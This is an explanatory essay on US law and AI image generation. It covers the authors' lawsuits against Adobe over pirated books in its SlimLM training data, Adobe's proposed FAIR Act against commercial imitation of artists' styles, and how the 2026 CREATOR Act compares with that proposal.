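Authors have sued Adobe in California. Elizabeth Lyon, who writes guides for non-fiction authors, filed a proposed class action on 16 December 2025, the date given in Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). Her complaint concerns SlimLM, which Adobe designed for working with documents on mobile devices.

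According to Dataconomy's *Adobe is sued for using pirated books to train AI* (2025), Adobe says it pre-trained SlimLM on SlimPajama-627B, an open dataset that the AI company Cerebras released in June 2023. Lyon alleges that Cerebras derived SlimPajama from an earlier dataset, RedPajama, and that it contained pirated books, including her own. Arthur Kleiner made similar claims in a second suit in February 2026. He alleges that the pirated books remained in SlimPajama even after Cerebras had cleaned the data and removed duplicates, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kleiner v Adobe Inc* (2026). Authors could trace this chain because Adobe had named the dataset instead of saying only that it had trained on "books and web pages".

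Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley is handling both cases, which she found to be related. Adobe's answer to Kleiner was due on 6 March 2026, and his case was still at an early stage in late April.

*Bartz* gives Adobe a good argument that the training itself was fair, but a weaker one about the copies. Adobe's position may be better than Anthropic's was, since the authors say Adobe got the books through a dataset that another company had published openly, while Anthropic got them from pirate libraries itself. The Copyright Office would count a developer's knowing use of pirated works against it, but not as decisive, so much may depend on what Adobe knew about SlimPajama. Adobe's argument on pages 3 and 4 of its 2023 comment does not help here, because it concerns what a model learns from the copies, not how the developer obtained them.

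## The proposed right against imitation of style, 2023 to 2026

Under Adobe's fair use argument, any AI model may learn an artist's style. On page 8 of the same comment, Adobe proposed letting artists sue people who use AI to imitate their style commercially.

### Why copyright leaves style free

Copyright does not protect ideas, and courts generally treat style as an idea. An illustrator who draws foxes in thick black ink under orange skies owns the copyright in those drawings, but anyone else may draw a badger in the same style.

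Style is hard to protect partly because it usually shows only across several works. The copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson argued that this makes it far too abstract for copyright, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024). However, the legal scholar Benjamin Sobel argues that courts do protect some of what people call style, and an imitation that reproduces protected parts of a particular picture can still infringe.

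According to Meyer, Rao argued that the gap mattered little while close imitation took skill and time, but that generative AI had removed this obstacle. Karla Ortiz told senators that people had used one Polish artist's name in prompts more than 400,000 times. An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. Northwestern JTIP's *When Style Becomes Substance* (2026) adds that imitations may also harm an artist's reputation, by leading people to associate the artist with subjects the artist finds objectionable.

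### What Adobe proposed in 2023

The Copyright Office summarised page 8 of Adobe's comment in a footnote. The FAIR Act would let artists sue anyone who intentionally uses AI tools to imitate their "unique personal style or likeness" for commercial gain. Rao told Axios (2023) that the idea came from conversations with creators who use Adobe's products, and that working out the details would take months.

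His other statements that year fill in some of the outline:

- **Use of AI.** The right would cover imitation through AI tools, so a painter who copies a style by hand would fall outside it.
- **Intent.** Accidental similarity would not count, nor would a picture made without knowledge of the artist, according to McKay, in *Adobe Proposes New FAIR Act to Protect Artists in Age of AI*.
- **Commercial gain.** Rao's blog post put the emphasis here. He wanted people to remain free to build on someone's style and sell the results under their own names, as The Fashion Law reported.
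- **Statutory damages.** A court could award a sum set by law without proof of loss. This matters to an illustrator, who can rarely show which commission she lost to an imitation.

Rao distinguished building on a style from the case of someone who typed an artist's name into a prompt and "passed off the output". Passing off usually means deceiving buyers about who made something, but the right he proposed in his Senate testimony required only that the impersonation be intentional and commercial. So it is unclear what the FAIR Act would have done about a seller who openly labelled a print as an AI imitation. Rao left the legal test to Congress and suggested at the hearing that senators could settle it in six months of deliberation.

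Rao was clearer about who should pay. He said in his written answers that the person misusing the tool should be accountable, and that the toolmaker's responsibility should typically depend on its contract with the user. Such a contract can determine whether Adobe covers a customer's legal costs, but it gives the imitated artist no claim against Adobe. Meyer pointed out that this arrangement would benefit Adobe and its peers.

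### Free to learn, restricted in use

The FAIR Act is compatible with Adobe's defence of training. An art student may learn to paint like Vermeer but may not sell the result as a Vermeer. Similarly, the law could let a model learn a style and still restrict what people do with its output. Because the new right would be separate from copyright, developers would not infringe it by copying pictures.

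Adobe's reasons are harder to reconcile. In his July testimony, Rao said statutory damages would address the unfairness of training a model on an artist's work when its outputs displace the artist. His later written answers repeat the sentence almost word for word but replace the reference to training with use "in a manner that could cause a creator direct economic harm". The later version fits Adobe's fair use argument better, because if training is part of the unfairness, artists have some case for payment even when nobody imitates them.

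*Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, an Axios piece sponsored by Adobe, gave a more tactical reason. It predicted that courts would allow training on some copyrighted works, and recommended acting on outputs because Congress could help artists there however the fair use cases turned out. That is sensible if the prediction is right, but it also leaves alone the training that Adobe wanted to keep lawful.

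The proposal would mostly help artists whose style is recognisable enough for people to ask for it. It would do little for a stock photographer whose pictures help train a model to generate hands, because the AI-generated images that may take her sales do not imitate her. Ortiz asked senators for consent, credit, compensation and transparency, but the FAIR Act would not require any of these for training.

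Adobe may also have had a product in mind. Rao told the Senate that Adobe was testing a model that would let consumers pay to make pictures in a participating artist's style. People have less reason to buy such a licence if they can lawfully imitate the artist for free. Artists could also gain from this business, but Adobe would be well placed to run it.

### The objections to owning a style

Google told the Copyright Office that a law protecting style would "inevitably inhibit creativity and impoverish the public domain". The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to restricting speech on the basis of something as "elusive" as style. The Motion Picture Association argued that copyright cannot cover style because it protects expression rather than ideas. That argument, as the Office quotes it, concerns existing copyright law, so it does not rule out a separate right. Google's and the Foundation's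 objections apply to any law that makes style a kind of property.

Adobe replied that it wanted to stop impersonation while leaving artists free to influence one another. Rao (2023), in *Why AI?*, described the aim as preserving "the ability to evolve and innovate style". This is a good answer to much of Google's concern, since an illustrator who is influenced by another artist but paints her own pictures would not be at risk. It is a weaker answer to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, because even when a seller has plainly tried to imitate someone, a court must still decide which features make up the style and whether the picture has enough of them.

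Ben Brooks of Stability AI also said at the July 2023 hearing that the line between improper use of a likeness and free experimentation with style was not easy to draw. He said it might be a matter for courts (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2024).

The best evidence of intent is usually the prompt, and McKay warned that AI companies might have to store everyone's prompts so that artists could prove their cases. At the hearing, Matthew Sag opposed statutory damages for a federal right of publicity (a right to control commercial use of one's name or likeness), calling them "a honeypot for opportunistic lawyers". He preferred injunctions and compensation for actual losses. His warning applies equally to Adobe's proposal, but without statutory damages many artists could not afford to sue.

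### The Copyright Office's answer in 2024

The Copyright Office's July 2024 report recommended a federal law against digital replicas, meaning realistic copies of a person's voice or appearance. It did not recommend including style "at this time". The Office took the artists' complaints seriously but thought that existing law might be enough:

- The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, prohibits passing off and other unfair competition.
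- The Federal Trade Commission had said that imitating a creator's style may be an unfair or deceptive practice.
- State publicity rights may protect a style that the public closely identifies with a particular performer.

The Office also noted that some developers had added their own restrictions. OpenAI, for example, had designed its DALL·E 3 image generator to refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. The Office said it might revisit its conclusion if existing protections proved inadequate.

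These laws work best against deception, but some imitations are openly labelled. Adobe Stock was selling one in 2024, a year after Adobe began campaigning against this kind of imitation. The picture's title described it as both "Ansel Adams-Style" and AI-generated, and it cost $79.99, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Ansel Adams Estate Condemns Adobe for Selling A.I.-Generated Images*. Buyers could see from the title that Adams had not taken the photograph, which would make a claim of passing off difficult. His estate complained publicly instead. By late July, a search for photographs in his style returned nothing, and Adobe said it was developing better tools to protect artists, as PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024) reported.

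### From PADRA to the CREATOR Act

In December 2024 Representative Darrell Issa introduced the Preventing Abuse of Digital Replicas Act (PADRA). Adobe's *An artist’s style is precious* (2024) welcomed the bill as a sign of momentum. But the sponsored Axios piece described PADRA as protecting likeness and voice, and Adobe continued to ask for a right that also covered style.

On 2 June 2026, Beth Van Duyne, a Texas Republican, and the Democrats Yvette Clarke and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill of that kind, the Creative Rights Ensuring Artists' Technique and Originality are Reserved (CREATOR) Act. Adobe championed it, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*. The table compares Adobe's 2023 outline with the text of U.S. Congress' *CREATOR Act* (2026).

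| | FAIR Act, as Adobe described it | CREATOR Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Protected subject | An artist's style or likeness | A visual artist's "distinctive visual characteristics", against imitation in still images |
| Knowledge | Intentional impersonation | The AI work must be designed to imitate the artist, and the defendant must know this or deliberately avoid finding out |
| Commercial use | Required | Not always required: public distribution also counts, including free posting online |
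| Remedies | Statutory damages, with no amount given | Injunctions, and either actual damages plus the imitator's profits or statutory damages of $10,000 to $150,000 per work |
| AI toolmakers | Responsibility typically left to contracts | Makers of general-purpose tools are liable only if they configure the tool to imitate an identified artist and advertise that it can |
| Sites hosting users' pictures | No safe harbour in Rao's outline | A safe harbour for sites that remove pictures promptly after a valid notice and ban repeat violators where appropriate |

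The bill defines the protected characteristics as visual elements that, taken together, appear consistently in an artist's public work and that the public associates with the artist. It excludes genres, movements and commonly used styles. This partly answers the objection that nobody can define style, because an artist would have to identify a particular combination of elements. But an illustrator early in her career may have no claim even if her style is distinctive, because few people know her work.

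An imitation must also be likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work. An openly labelled imitation can qualify under the second condition, which closes the gap the Ansel Adams picture exposed. That condition could cover many imitations, since the bill sets no minimum effect on the market.

Adams's estate might still not hold the right. It lasts for the artist's life plus ten years, and heirs can renew it in five-year steps up to fifty years after death. Adams died in 1984, so the first ten years ended in 1994, long before there was any right to renew. The bill does not specify whether his estate could begin a term now.

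Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* describes the bill as aimed at deliberate commercial impersonation and says it does not restrict fan work. But the bill's list of exempt uses, which includes parody, commentary and teaching, does not mention fan work, and the bill's definition of public distribution includes posting a picture without selling it.

Adobe's leading example may also fall outside the proposed right. An AI platform approached Fabiola Lara, an illustrator in Philadelphia, with AI images imitating her work to show what its technology could do. If it showed the images only to her, it may not have distributed them publicly, and it is uncertain whether a private sales pitch counts as commercial exploitation. A general-purpose platform would also not be liable for providing the tool unless it had both configured the tool to imitate her and advertised that ability.

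The bill gives AI developers further protection. Artists could not sue under the Act over training alone, and a model's mere ability to imitate an artist would not count as evidence that its developer had trained it on her work. This evidence rule is not expressly limited to suits under the Act, so a developer might try to use it in a copyright case, although another clause preserves copyright protection. The bill would thus write into law the division Adobe proposed in 2023, leaving training to copyright law and confining the new right mainly to outputs. Van Duyne told Axios that technology platforms largely supported the bill because one federal framework would be easier to follow than a patchwork of state laws.

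The CREATOR Act also allows artists to assign the style right in writing, so a publisher with enough bargaining power could demand an assignment as a condition of work. The Copyright Office had advised against letting people permanently transfer their rights in digital replicas and preferred licences with safeguards.

### An illustrator and her imitators

Suppose the illustrator who draws inky foxes has become well known for them. A print seller types her name into an image generator and sells ten of the resulting designs. Copyright helps her only if a print reproduces protected parts of one of her drawings. The FAIR Act was written for cases like this and would let her seek statutory damages.

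She would also have a strong claim under the CREATOR Act, with the prompt as evidence of intent. The damages are harder to predict. The bill sets a minimum of $10,000 per work for intentional impersonation by a "commercial actor", and $50,000 for "willful violations involving intentional targeting and commercial exploitation". The print seller seems to fit both descriptions. If the court awarded statutory damages for all ten designs, the total could be at least $100,000 or $500,000, depending on which minimum applied.

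A hobbyist uses the same prompt and posts a picture of a fox online for free. Copyright again does not protect the style. If the picture closely copied one of her drawings, it might infringe, though the lack of a commercial purpose would help his fair use defence. The FAIR Act would not apply, because he gained nothing.

The CREATOR Act might apply because he distributed the picture publicly. If he clearly labelled it as an AI imitation, she would probably have to show that it was likely to affect the market for her work, which would be difficult for one free picture. Both levels of statutory damages refer to commercial conduct, so she could probably win only an injunction and any actual losses or profits. She could also send a notice to the website, which would have a strong incentive to remove the picture. If he had kept it on his own computer, she would have no claim under the bill.

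Another seller, who has never heard of her, asks for "a fox in ink at sunset" and sells the result. He would owe her nothing under the FAIR Act or the CREATOR Act, because he did not set out to imitate her. Copyright is stricter in one respect, because his ignorance would not by itself excuse him if the model happened to reproduce one of her drawings. Otherwise she has no remedy, even if she loses as many sales to him as to the seller who typed her name.

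### The critics and the bill's progress

Many of the bill's critics raised the problem of defining style. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said there was "a lot of ambiguity" in the word, in remarks reproduced on a blog by Currier, and noted that some elements of a style are common to a genre. Tedium (2026) discussed the bill alongside the guitar maker Fender's attempt to control a body shape that many musicians consider generic. The comparison is a useful warning about what well-resourced owners might claim, though the CREATOR Act at least excludes commonly used visual styles.

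My Modern Met's *This New Law Could Finally Give Artists Legal Protection Against AI Theft* reported the opposite worry, that wealthy companies could use the uncertainty to defeat artists' claims. It also said that artists could take action against AI platforms that let others copy their work. This overstates the bill, given how much it protects general-purpose systems.

Axios asked the sponsors whether artists should register their styles. Van Duyne thought this unnecessary because an ordinary observer could recognise an imitation. Clarke suggested that an independent arbitrator could assess claims, but the bill does not create one. Grimmelmann's point suggests that recognition will not always be enough, because an observer may notice a resemblance without knowing whether it comes from the artist or the genre.

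The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* noted that the bill does not regulate AI training. It also mentioned the many AI pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, that appeared after OpenAI released an image feature in 2025. Those pictures may be a difficult case under the bill because it defines an artist as a human individual. A studio would apparently have to acquire an individual artist's rights and show that the public associated the style with that person.

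LegiScan's *CREATOR Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, became a cosponsor on 23 June, according to PolicyRisk. Congress had not enacted the bill by early December 2026. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The NO FAKES Act, a separate bill that would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness, had advanced further. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). In November lawmakers were still debating its effect on free speech (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). The bill does not explicitly address visual style, so passing it would not give the illustrator a claim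 over her foxes.
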